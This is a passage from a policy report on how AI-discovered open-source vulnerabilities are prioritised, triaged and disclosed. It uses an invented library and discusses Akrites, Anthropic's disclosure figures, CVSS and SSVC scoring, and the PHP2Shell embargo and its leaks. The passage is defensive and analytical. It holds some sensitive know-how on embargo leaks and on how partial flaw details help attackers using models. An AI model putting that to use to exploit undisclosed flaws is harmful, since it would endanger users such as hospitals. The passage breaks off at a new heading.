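Suppose libparcel has 50,000 dependents and contributors from two organisations. For brevity, this example uses only these two signals. Dependents have a threshold of 500,000 and a weight of 2, and organisations have a threshold of 10 and a weight of 1. The dependents give log(50,001) / log(500,001), or about 0.82. The organisations give log(3) / log(11), or about 0.46. The score is (2 × 0.82 + 0.46) / 3, or about 0.70.

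| Library | Dependents | Contributing organisations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libparcel | 50,000 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Equally used, better supported | 50,000 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Little used, well supported | 1,430 | 10 | 0.70 |

Libparcel would score 0.82 on dependents alone, but its shortage of contributors lowers its score by 0.12. This gives it the same score as a library that has about a thirty-fifth as many dependents but support from ten organisations. That is defensible in a measure of influence, since companies tend to send engineers to projects they value. But libparcel should have higher priority for scanning, because a flaw in it would affect far more software and there are fewer people to notice it. The other signals in the full score, including the number of contributors and how often they change the code, also favour busy projects.

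OpenSSF (2023) explains that users can change the score's weights. A programme could set the weight for organisations to zero, but it would lose useful information. It would do better to choose targets by their exposure and how many other projects depend on them, and to use the number of contributors to decide how much help to send with the reports.

### Whether members' software comes first

Some priority for members is unavoidable, because they can authorise scans of their own products and they employ people who can fix the flaws found. It is harder to decide how a programme should use shared engineers and donated model time on open-source code.

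In its open letter, Akrites promises to protect "critical" open-source software but gives no test for what is critical. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News asked about this soon after the launch, according to The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*. Matt Wilson of Amazon Web Services said in the open letter that his company was committed to securing "the projects our customers depend on". That is a natural aim for a cloud company whose customers include hospitals and governments as well as banks, and it isn't evidence that Akrites puts members first.

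Members and the public largely share an interest in scanning software that nearly everyone uses, such as curl and OpenSSL, but their interests diverge for less widely used software. If 19 founders each nominated the libraries in their own products, a library used mainly in medical devices might get no nominations, even if many hospitals relied on it. Alpha-Omega could overlook the same kind of library, since its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Citi. However, its stated mission extends to small components that individuals maintain.

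A programme could deal with much of this without having to reveal any flaws. It could publish its criteria, reserve part of its capacity for nominations from outsiders, and report afterwards what share of its scanning went to software that no member had nominated.

### Scanning no faster than people can fix

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Even so, a gap this large raises the question of whether programmes should slow down.

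In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF and Akrites said each report brings two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. At that rate, a batch of 45 would take 90 to 360 hours. If libparcel's two volunteers each had five hours a week to spare, the batch would take them between nine weeks and eight months, leaving no time for other work on the project. Even curl, with a larger team, scheduled a summer break in 2026 after about four months of what daniel.haxx.se's *cURL and libcurl* calls "huge pressure".

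Scanning software faster than its flaws can be repaired also creates a store of undisclosed flaws that could leak. Akrites's founders call such a flaw in a widely used package "in effect, a weapon". If a programme has not scanned a package such as libparcel, it has no findings about that package to leak.

Flaws exist whether or not a programme looks for them, and attackers will keep looking while it waits for maintainers. Nobody can tell before a scan whether a library contains one critical flaw or forty trivial ones. Under a strict rule of "no scan without a free maintainer", only attackers would examine the most neglected code.

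It would make more sense to base any slowdown on severity. A programme could scan heavily used, exposed libraries promptly, report the serious flaws, and hold back the minor ones until the maintainers ask for them. Before scanning a library like libparcel, it should line up an engineer to help. Money for scanning won't provide that help by itself. Anthropic has put $35 million of Claude credits into a fund for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. The credits will pay for a great deal of model time, including time spent drafting patches, but somebody still has to decide whether each patch is right.

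### Avoiding duplicate scans without sharing the list

If Akrites and Athena both scan the same version of libparcel with the same model, much of the second scan is wasted. The programmes could avoid this by keeping a shared list of what each has scanned, but a bank's list would show which software it runs, and attackers could learn where to look from a list that included results.

For many open-source projects, the scan itself need not be secret. Applications to OSS Scanner are already public, and an attacker learns little from knowing that Anthropic is scanning curl. The programmes could keep a public register of such projects and keep secret only the findings and the members' private inventories.

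For the rest, members could send their lists to a neutral coordinator, perhaps Akrites or the US government's Gold Eagle. The coordinator would tell them only that a scan had already taken place. This is simple, but the coordinator would hold every member's inventory.

Replacing each library's name with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the original text, would not hide much, because anyone could hash the names of all the popular libraries and look for matches. Hashing works better for vulnerability reports, whose text is much harder to guess. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes how the company already attaches hashes to the findings on its public dashboard and can later reveal the report behind each one.

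A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two programmes find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest:

1. Akrites and Athena each convert every library version on their list into a number, using the same public rule.
2. Each raises its numbers to a secret power, in a kind of arithmetic where working backwards is impractical, and sends the results to the other.
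3. Each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. They compare the results. If libparcel's number is h and the secret powers are a and b, both sides end up with h^(ab), so the entries match. Entries that appear on only one list match nothing.

A dishonest participant could still submit every popular library and see which ones matched. The programmes would therefore need to limit the length of each list, and would probably need an auditor to check that the entries were genuine.

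They would also have to agree on what counts as the same scan. An entry should include the exact version of the code, the date and the model, since a scan from May may be a poor guide to what a newer model would find in November. Some overlap is worthwhile. Apache ran its own scanning system and Glasswing's over the same repositories, and used the comparison to learn what each was good at and to tune the Glasswing scans.

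## Checking, merging and ranking findings before they are shared

A bank scans libparcel, the invented library, with one of the restricted models and gets 40 findings. Several describe the same flaw in different words, some are wrong, and one describes a flaw that would let an attacker take over a hospital scanner. Before anything goes to the two volunteers, somebody has to pick out that finding and show that the flaw is real. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

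### The path through Akrites

Akrites has four stated stages: intake, deduplication and validation, remediation, and synchronised disclosure. Its platform builds on Carnegie Mellon's VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a system for flaws that affect many suppliers at once. A coordinator opens a case in VINCE and invites the vendors concerned. They all share one private record, where they can question the finder and state whether the flaw affects their products. This is much better than forwarding emails, but it helps only after a coordinator has decided that a flaw deserves a case, and Akrites has to make that decision thousands of times.

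The bank must submit a patch with each finding. Robinson, Akrites's chief technology officer, told Poireault that "just finding the problem is not useful". The rule should deter people who forward a model's output without understanding it. Robinson had told Axios in March that many people who reported flaws could not answer maintainers' follow-up questions. But a model can write a plausible patch as easily as a plausible report, and a bank without the staff to fix a flaw may not be able to judge the patch or the report.

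An engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw by running the bank's demonstration against the affected version of libparcel on an isolated machine. A crash alone proves little, so the engineer also has to show that a stranger's file could reach the faulty code in normal use and that the crash could lead to something worse. Models' reports have improved, but Robinson said in Sonatype's *Defending Open Source in the Age of AI* that they are still "super verbose" and that the models sometimes hallucinate.

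Someone must also compare the finding with public CVE records, libparcel's bug tracker and Akrites's other open cases. It also helps to check the newest code, in case the maintainers have already fixed the flaw. According to Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, Chainguard's Athena routinely traces when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the latest version still contains it. Two reports of the same flaw may share hardly any wording, so Akrites uses language models to suggest matches.

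Robinson's estimate that 30% of Akrites's early reports were duplicates is rough, because he gave it before the platform was running. The share probably also varies a lot between projects. Many people scan curl, for example, but the bank may be the only organisation that has ever scanned libparcel.

If the finding survives, Akrites rates it and tests the patch. The finished report contains a clear description, a demonstration of the flaw, a test that detects the flaw in the old code, another that shows the flaw is gone, and the patch. The volunteers can accept the patch or write their own. Robinson hopes this will let maintainers review a report in an hour or two, instead of the two to eight hours he says it takes now.

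Patch the Planet works in a similar way. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says, "Anyone can file an issue, flex, and walk away." By 22 June the programme's engineers had publicly proposed 64 code changes, and maintainers had accepted 37. Those projects had volunteered, though, while Akrites will also be writing to people who have never heard of it.

The last decision is whether and how to send the report. Akrites uses the project's own reporting channel where there is one, and sets the embargo according to the project's policy. Libparcel may have neither a channel nor a policy. If so, an engineer will have to find the volunteers and ask how they want to receive the report and what embargo they want.

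### How many findings are real

Anthropic pays outside companies to do much of the work that Akrites shares between its own staff and its members' engineers. Six security firms reproduce Claude's findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
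| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |

Of the 6,376 candidates that a firm has reviewed, 6,009 were real, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The reviewed candidates are only one in six of the total, and they aren't a random sample because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. The rate may not hold for the other 31,590.

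The definition is also broad enough to include bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. The choice of definition makes a large difference. In curl's first batch of unreviewed reports, 91% described real bugs, but the curl team accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that counting patches is a more reliable but slower way to measure impact.

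Trail of Bits' *Issues found* counts 2,036 potential bugs reported under Patch the Planet. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The total includes reports closed during triage, so these figures don't give a true-positive rate that can be compared with Anthropic's.

The table also shows that firms confirmed about 4,100 more findings than went to maintainers after review. Some of the difference comes from duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity, and that human review limits the pace of the whole programme.

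### Severity and urgency

Whether a bug is dangerous often depends on how people use the software. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, points out that maintainers need a lot of knowledge to judge this, and that somebody may publish a CVE with an "absurdly high score" before they can. Users' security scanners then keep raising warnings until the maintainers change something. Anthropic's records list the severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately, so disagreements stay visible.

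The basic CVSS score for the libparcel flaw was 8.8. Under version 3.1, the assessor calculates one number for the damage and another for how easily an attacker can do it:

damage = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The 0.44 appears three times because the attacker gains full control over the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the data. In the second line, the four values after 8.22 represent an attack that works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no account, and requires a user to open the file. The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the scanner unpacks files as they arrive, no user has to do anything, so the 0.62 becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 9.8, which is critical. The flaw's category therefore depends on how a particular product handles files, and libparcel's volunteers have never seen that product.

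Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where VINCE also comes from, developed it and worked with CISA on a version for the US government. In CISA's decision tree, the assessor answers four questions:

1. Is anyone attacking the flaw, or has anyone published a working attack?
2. Could an attacker automate the attack from start to finish?
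3. Would it give the attacker total or only partial control of the software?
4. How much harm would it do to the organisation's essential work and to the public?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching for changes. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, with managers involved, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

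Suppose a user has to open the file, so the attack is hard to automate, and the attack gives total control. The hospital would answer "high" to the last question because patients could be harmed, while the owner of a hobby photography site would answer "low".

| What is known | CVSS score | Hospital | Photography site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks, nothing published | 8.8 | Track* | Track |
| Someone publishes a working attack | 8.8 | Attend | Track |
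| Attacks are under way | 8.8 | Act | Track |

CVSS has optional measures for threats and local conditions, but most published scores leave them out. SSVC makes them central, which suits the hospital better but is less useful to Akrites because a central team seldom knows where a library runs. SSVC has a separate decision tree for coordinators, who consider factors such as whether the report is credible, how many suppliers the flaw affects, whether those suppliers respond, and whether the public is at risk. A triage team could use that tree to choose its cases, then publish a CVSS score for the companies whose tools need one.

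It is unclear how much Akrites will rank reports by danger. Robinson told Poireault that the team would prioritise reports using lists defined by members, and gave reports from Lightwell and Athena as an example. There is a practical case for this, since those programmes should already have done some of the checking. But a report's source is a poor guide to its urgency, and a serious libparcel flaw reported by an independent researcher shouldn't wait behind a minor one from Athena.

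### When reports arrive faster than a team can check them

Suppose a team receives 70 reports a month, which was the peak for OpenSSL's inbox, including enquiries. If 30% are duplicates, as Akrites's estimate suggests, 49 are left to check. Assuming the team can check 30 a month, its backlog grows by 19 every month.

| After | Reports waiting | Time to clear them with no new arrivals |
|---|---|---|
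| 1 month | 19 | Under 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 114 | Nearly 4 months |
| 12 months | 228 | Over 7 months |

By the sixth month, a new report would wait nearly four months to be opened by a team that took reports in order of arrival. A typical 90-day embargo that started when the report arrived would already have expired.

The example overstates how well the team would keep up, because it assumes that spotting a duplicate takes no time. In Robinson's account of the workflow, engineers validate the demonstration, tests and patch before they remove duplicates. If they followed that order strictly, they would have to check all 70 reports, and their backlog would grow by 40 a month. Screening automatically for duplicates before anyone tries to reproduce a finding would help more than adding several engineers.

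The team could also keep up by cutting the average time per report by about 40%, which would let it check 49 reports in the time it now takes to check 30. Otherwise it has to rank the reports and accept that it may never reach those at the bottom. An early ranking relies on unchecked claims, often including the model's own severity rating, so a real flaw that the model underrates could stay in the queue indefinitely.

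### Merged or dropped by mistake

Suppose two reports describe crashes at the same line of libparcel. A bad length check causes one crash, and the program using memory it has already released causes the other. A model merges the reports, the volunteers fix the length check, and Akrites closes both reports. The second flaw remains, and the advisory now draws attackers to that part of the code.

Failing to merge duplicate findings wastes maintainers' time. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November after discovering that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers had therefore received the same flaw more than once from one company, even though it had a process for preventing this. Counting flaws isn't simple, either. For example, one FreeBSD finding on Anthropic's dashboard has two CVE identifiers, and its title names faults in two different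 functions.

An easy check helps catch wrong merges. Before closing a case, an engineer should run the demonstration from every merged report against the patched code. If one still works, either its report describes a different flaw or the patch is incomplete.

Wrongly rejecting a real flaw is harder to notice than reporting a false one. An engineer may fail to reproduce a real flaw because the hospital scanner uses unusual settings, or may decide that nobody would use libparcel in the way the attack requires. Maintainers will complain about false alarms, but nobody complains about a wrong rejection until an attack, so a team under pressure to send fewer reports will tend to reject too many.

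The person who submitted the finding is best placed to object, but Robinson's eight-step account of the workflow includes no appeal. A reporter could still write to libparcel's volunteers directly, unless a membership agreement forbids it. The CVE programme has a procedure for disputing its records, which can help a maintainer who thinks a published flaw is harmless but is little use for a finding that never got a record. The hospital can't appeal, because it doesn't know the finding exists.

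Akrites could fix most of this by giving reporters a written reason for each rejection and letting them ask for a second engineer to review it. It should also let maintainers see the findings it rejected in their own projects. Anthropic's ledger is a partial model because the company never removes a finding's hash and marks the findings it withdraws. Outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they can't tell whether each one was right.

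### Sparing maintainers without creating a bottleneck

The main argument for a central team is that it saves maintainers time. At two to eight hours each, the 49 distinct reports in the example would take maintainers 98 to 392 hours. If Robinson meets his target, they would take 49 to 98 hours, and the maintainers would never see the 21 duplicates. That is still far too much for two volunteers with ten hours a week between them, but few libraries the size of libparcel will get 49 reports in a month. In its open letter, Akrites also promises each project one predictable partner in place of "a hundred uncoordinated reports".

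Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go language's security team, doubts that outsiders can contribute much. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that maintainers can run the models themselves and that the hard part is deciding which results are real. Maintainers still have to check a stranger's verdict unless they already trust that person. This is a serious objection to Akrites in its first few months, but it will weaken if Akrites's reports prove reliable. Some of the engineers that members lend may also already be maintainers of the projects concerned. And having maintainers run the models themselves suits Go, which has a security team, better than it suits libparcel.

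GitHub's experience shows how a central reviewer can become a bottleneck. Its staff check public security advisories and handle requests for CVE identifiers. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that private vulnerability reports on its platform rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub made a record number of advisory decisions from March to May, over 6,000 a month, but the work still exceeded its capacity, according to Saini. GitHub already had a backlog in September 2023, when its database held 197,609 unreviewed advisories, according to *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025).

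Robinson says Akrites's system can take tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. But if each patch takes maintainers one to two hours, 100 patches a day would take 100 to 200 hours, or the full-time work of 13 to 25 people. Speeding up the central team would then only move the backlog to the maintainers.

Delay is also more dangerous at Akrites than at GitHub, where many of the waiting advisories described flaws that were already public. Most of the flaws in Akrites's queue are secret, and each of these comes with a demonstration. Anyone who broke into the platform would get flaws that engineers had already confirmed and ranked. A central store can reduce the number of organisations that hold details of each flaw, but it makes a single leak much worse.

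Yuan, in *[RFC] VEGA*, proposes a public dashboard, with no secret store, for Linux kernel bugs that language models find. It would check for duplicates, include suggested fixes and limit how fast reports go out. Anyone could see what others had already reported. This fits the kernel's rule that AI-found bugs are public, and the kernel has many developers who can respond. Publishing a serious libparcel flaw in the same way could give attackers weeks to use it before either volunteer had time to write a fix.

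For a library like that, private triage is worth the risk, as long as Akrites doesn't hold back a serious flaw while it perfects the report. Perron has said the team will try to involve maintainers early. If a flaw could endanger patients, Akrites should tell the library's volunteers the day an engineer reproduces it. They may know at once whether it is real, and they can start on a fix while Akrites finishes the tests.

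## Who receives reports and patches before the public

Once libparcel's two volunteers have written a fix, somebody has to decide which organisations to tell before the public and how much each needs to know. Early notice lets more users update on the day the vulnerability is made public, but any recipient could leak the details before then.

### What to share

An early recipient doesn't have to get everything:

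| What the recipient gets | What it can do | What an attacker would gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| News that a flaw exists, with a release date | Have staff ready | A place to look |
| The details | Check its own products, or help write the fix | Most of an attack |
| The patch | Build and test its own update | The details, after some work |
| A ready-built fixed version | Protect its machines at once | The details, after more work |
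| A network filter that blocks attacks | Protect machines without changing them | Hints about the flaw |

The information in the first row used to be fairly harmless. Now an attacker who learns only that libparcel has a critical flaw can use a model to search that one library for it. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

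The methods in the last two rows let a company protect customers without telling them what is wrong. A customer who gets a ready-built version can still compare it with the old one to look for the flaw. A customer protected by a filter may have nothing to examine if the filter runs on the security company's own servers.

### The linux-distros list

The established model for early notice is linux-distros, a private mailing list for organisations that publish versions of Linux. Openwall, the security project that hosts it, sets out the rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Under its long-standing admission rules, an applicant must:

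- actively maintain an operating system that people outside its own organisation use;
- have at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public;
- do more than rebuild another distributor's product, unless it can show that membership would get fixes to its users sooner;
- take part in the public oss-security list, and find an established participant from outside the organisation to vouch for it;
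- help with the list's work.

The track record matters because early notice is wasted on a distributor that takes a month to ship a fix anyway.

Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their own users, and may tell only the colleagues needed for that work. A narrow exception allows discreet changes to a distributor's most essential infrastructure, such as the servers that deliver updates. An embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Whoever brings a flaw to the list must also post it publicly on oss-security when the embargo ends.

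These rules are public, apply to every applicant and have nothing to do with money. But they cover only operating systems. A cloud company may qualify because it publishes its own version of Linux, while the hospital and the scanner maker can't. Membership would not help the scanner maker much anyway, because it needs about 90 days to supply a fix. With 14 days' notice, hospitals would still be exposed for about 76 days after publication.

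In the August 2026 discussion of Akrites on oss-security, Coopersmith hoped that Akrites would use the existing list for software that distributors package rather than create a new forum, but pointed out that plenty of software falls outside the distributors' scope and may need a different process. Perron replied that Akrites wanted to make disclosure easy for upstream projects "without re-inventing anything". That is a sensible answer for the copies of libparcel that come with Linux, but it doesn't help with the copies inside hospital scanners, which no existing process covers.

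Engineers whom members lend to Akrites also learn of flaws early. An engineer from a bank may reproduce a flaw in libparcel weeks before any distributor hears of it, and the bank runs libparcel too. The linux-distros rules would bar the engineer from using that knowledge to protect the bank. Akrites should say whether it restricts its members' engineers in the same way.

### Tests for adding a recipient

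Any one of three reasons is enough to justify telling an organisation early: it may be able to write some or all of the fix, it may be able to protect many users, or people may suffer grave harm if it hears late. The organisation must also be able to keep the secret and do something useful with the extra time.

For libparcel, the tests might work out like this:

| Organisation | Reason to tell it early | What it needs |
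|---|---|---|
| Linux distributor | It delivers the fix to most users | The patch |
| Cloud company | It runs libparcel for thousands of customers | The patch, or enough detail to write a filter |
| Scanner maker | Nobody else can update the scanners | The details and the patch |
| Hospital | Patients could be harmed | A date, and a filter if there is one |
| Photography site | None | Nothing |

Hospitals are the hardest case when deciding what to share before the public release. A hospital that uses a vulnerable scanner has the most to lose, which is a reason to tell it everything, but it can't repair the scanner. It could disconnect the scanner or have staff on duty on the release date, and it doesn't need technical details to do either. There are also thousands of hospitals, and details shared with all of them would probably leak within a week.

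Early notice usually goes to intermediaries such as large distributors, because one notice to a distributor's security team might protect a million machines. Reaching as many machines through individual hospitals would take thousands of notices, each of which could leak. This practice also favours organisations that are already large.

An organisation's record is the best evidence that it can keep a secret. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese maker of network security products, from its early-notice programme for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Most organisations have no record, good or bad, so a programme has to rely on signed confidentiality agreements and on limiting access to a few named people.

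### PHP, August to October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws that let a stranger run code on a server. The security company Wiz named the pair PHP2Shell, and both scored 9.2 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

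In 2024, PHP's developers already knew part of the problem, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). One had noticed it while fixing an issue from an outside audit. Nobody could show a practical attack at the time, and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, such as forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

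Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through OpenAI's Patch the Planet. On 11 August it reported a working attack that exploited the problem from 2024, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Google-owned Wiz reported it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more ways to exploit it on 18 September.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. Calif said it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than which model it used. An attacker with similar knowledge could therefore have found the same vulnerability, and Wiz needed only 13 days longer than Calif.

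PHP's developers wrote the fix, and from 11 August it was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz supplied the attacks that showed how serious the problem was. OpenAI and its partners also brought in government agencies. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, published guidance on its firewall protection, but it is unclear when the company first learned of the flaws or how much it contributed before the release.

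Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the plan was to get fixes to the largest web hosts before publication. Distributors also got the patch early so they could have updates ready. The release date was 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. If PHP's developers had relied only on the linux-distros mailing list, its 14-day embargo limit would have kept them from telling anyone before 8 October.

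On 17 October, four days before the fix came out, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit two critical PHP flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker suggests that the attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves, but it isn't known which.

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the PHP flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0, as EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports. A forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The user had not known about any restrictions.

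Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread. According to the foundation, this "accelerated development" of attack code (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation followed several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked.

PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. They could not release it sooner because the fix was still being packaged. Two people who package PHP for widely used versions of Linux were on holiday and had to change their plans to meet the earlier date, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). One of them, Ondřej Surý, is a volunteer.

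Early on 21 October, Chainguard published software images (ready-to-run packages of a program and everything it needs) that contained the fix. The foundation said attackers could now study the fix "in binary form" while everyone else waited, and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of other people's work. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

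Daniel Scherzer, one of PHP's release managers, put the PHP2Shell fixes into the public code at 13:35 UTC. The announcement followed at about 14:00, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026). For about 25 minutes, anyone watching the code could see the fixes before most users had heard of them. The developers released four new versions and prepared fixes for three older ones that they no longer normally support.

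Scherzer had the fix before the announcement but chose not to install it on his own website. He told the podcast that the community had trusted him to help release PHP, not to protect himself first. The developers did update php.net, PHP's official site, before the announcement, which is easy to defend because people would go there for the fix. The linux-distros rules make much the same distinction.

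### What harm followed

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attacks began shortly after the release. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions. Most presumably failed, and Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass hacking.

On 28 October, evidence emerged that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). The owner of a firewall that runs PHP, like the owner of a hospital scanner that contains libparcel, may not know that the software is there, and has to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix.

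Many ordinary users were in a similar position. Operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Kubisz explains in *PHP2Shell and Docker* (2026) that people who host their own budgeting tools, wikis or webmail often run PHP without realising it. Each program may include its own copy of PHP, which its publisher has to rebuild. Some publishers did this within hours, and others took days.

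Other servers may never get the fix. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a threat-analysis service, that counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, about 15%, used versions that PHP's developers no longer support. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might go unpatched. Choosing different early recipients would have done little to protect those systems.

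Whittaker concluded that the embargo "largely held" and that coordinated disclosure had worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the process was in some ways a model but broke down "at the moment of truth". Each is right about part of the process. Several organisations kept a very valuable secret for ten weeks, which is impressive, but lost control of it in the last two days, when the number of people who knew was probably at its highest.

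It is harder to say how much early notice helped. Whittaker notes that the flaws were difficult to exploit, which would have slowed attackers anyway, and hundreds of sites were offline when the fix came out. The large hosts could help separate the effect of early notice from these other factors by reporting how many websites they had protected before the announcement.

The secrecy also meant that few people could review the fixes. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). OpenSSF warns that this can happen when few people can review a patch. A wider group might have caught the mistake but would also have been more likely to leak.

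### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended releasing the images early by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports "don't hold up" and that the early release was the wrong call.

Several security companies besides Amazon saw attempted attacks before the fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. PHP's release managers saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws successfully before the release. Both accounts can be true, because the attempts may have failed.

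If Lorenc was right about the attacks, that was a good reason to ask PHP's developers to publish sooner so that everyone could start updating, but a much weaker reason for one company to go first. Its own customers gained a few hours, while its images gave attackers something to study. No one has shown that an attacker used the images, and the leaked video may have done more harm. Even so, if any early recipient could end an embargo on its own judgement, the most nervous recipient would decide the publication date for everyone.

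Broadcom, which also sells hardened images, held its images until the foundation published. It then released them to customers in less than an hour and released its free images that afternoon, according to Broadcom (2026). The company has an obvious interest in looking better than a competitor, but the example shows that a vendor can release quickly without releasing before the foundation.

### OpenAI's five stages

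On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its two months of work on the case. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix. They also use advanced models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, or a security company might write a filter.
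3. Responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the plan for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and keep helping people install the fix.

Whether an organisation gets early access depends on how far it can protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, which would make it harder to favour a partner over its competitor. Each recipient gets only what its job requires. One might get a list of signs of attack to look for in network logs, and another might get a working exploit.

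OpenAI's criteria are close to the tests above, but they lack a separate criterion for grave harm. A hospital protects only its own systems, so it would score low on its protective role no matter how badly its patients might suffer. It would probably have to wait for the fourth stage. That may be acceptable if someone has given it a filter by then, but grave harm should still count separately.

Maintainers make the final decision about who learns of a flaw first. This is the most important rule in the plan, because it keeps OpenAI from using early notice to reward its own customers and partners. Maintainers also know best when a fix is ready, but they often don't know who uses their software. Libparcel's volunteers have never heard of the scanner maker, so they would need somebody, perhaps Akrites, to suggest recipients and explain why each one matters. Maintainers may also disagree among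 themselves, as PHP's developers did for two years. PHP's security team is now moving to majority votes, and the foundation says its leaders would hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix had stalled.

The plan lists four reasons to reconsider the release date: an attack, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a delay in fixing it that puts users at greater risk. At least two of these arose in the PHP case. Evidence of an attempted attack already existed on 17 October, but the date changed only after the leak on 20 October. It is unclear whether Amazon had recognised the attempted attack before the 20th, or told PHP's developers about it. It would help if the plan also required early recipients to report any sign of an attack within hours, and named a person to decide what to do about it.

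The plan would also benefit from a rule for recipients who publish early. Openwall can remove a distributor from its list, but a group formed around a single flaw has no lasting membership to revoke. Its members would have to agree beforehand that anyone who publishes early gets no notice of the next flaw. There will be more flaws to share, since OpenAI said it was already working on several other significant ones and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months".

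OpenAI has asked for advice on some of the hardest questions, including how long secrecy should last and how to fix versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. That could help with abandoned servers, but it would mean giving a working attack to the people assigned to do the patching.

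### Protecting customers before the public fix

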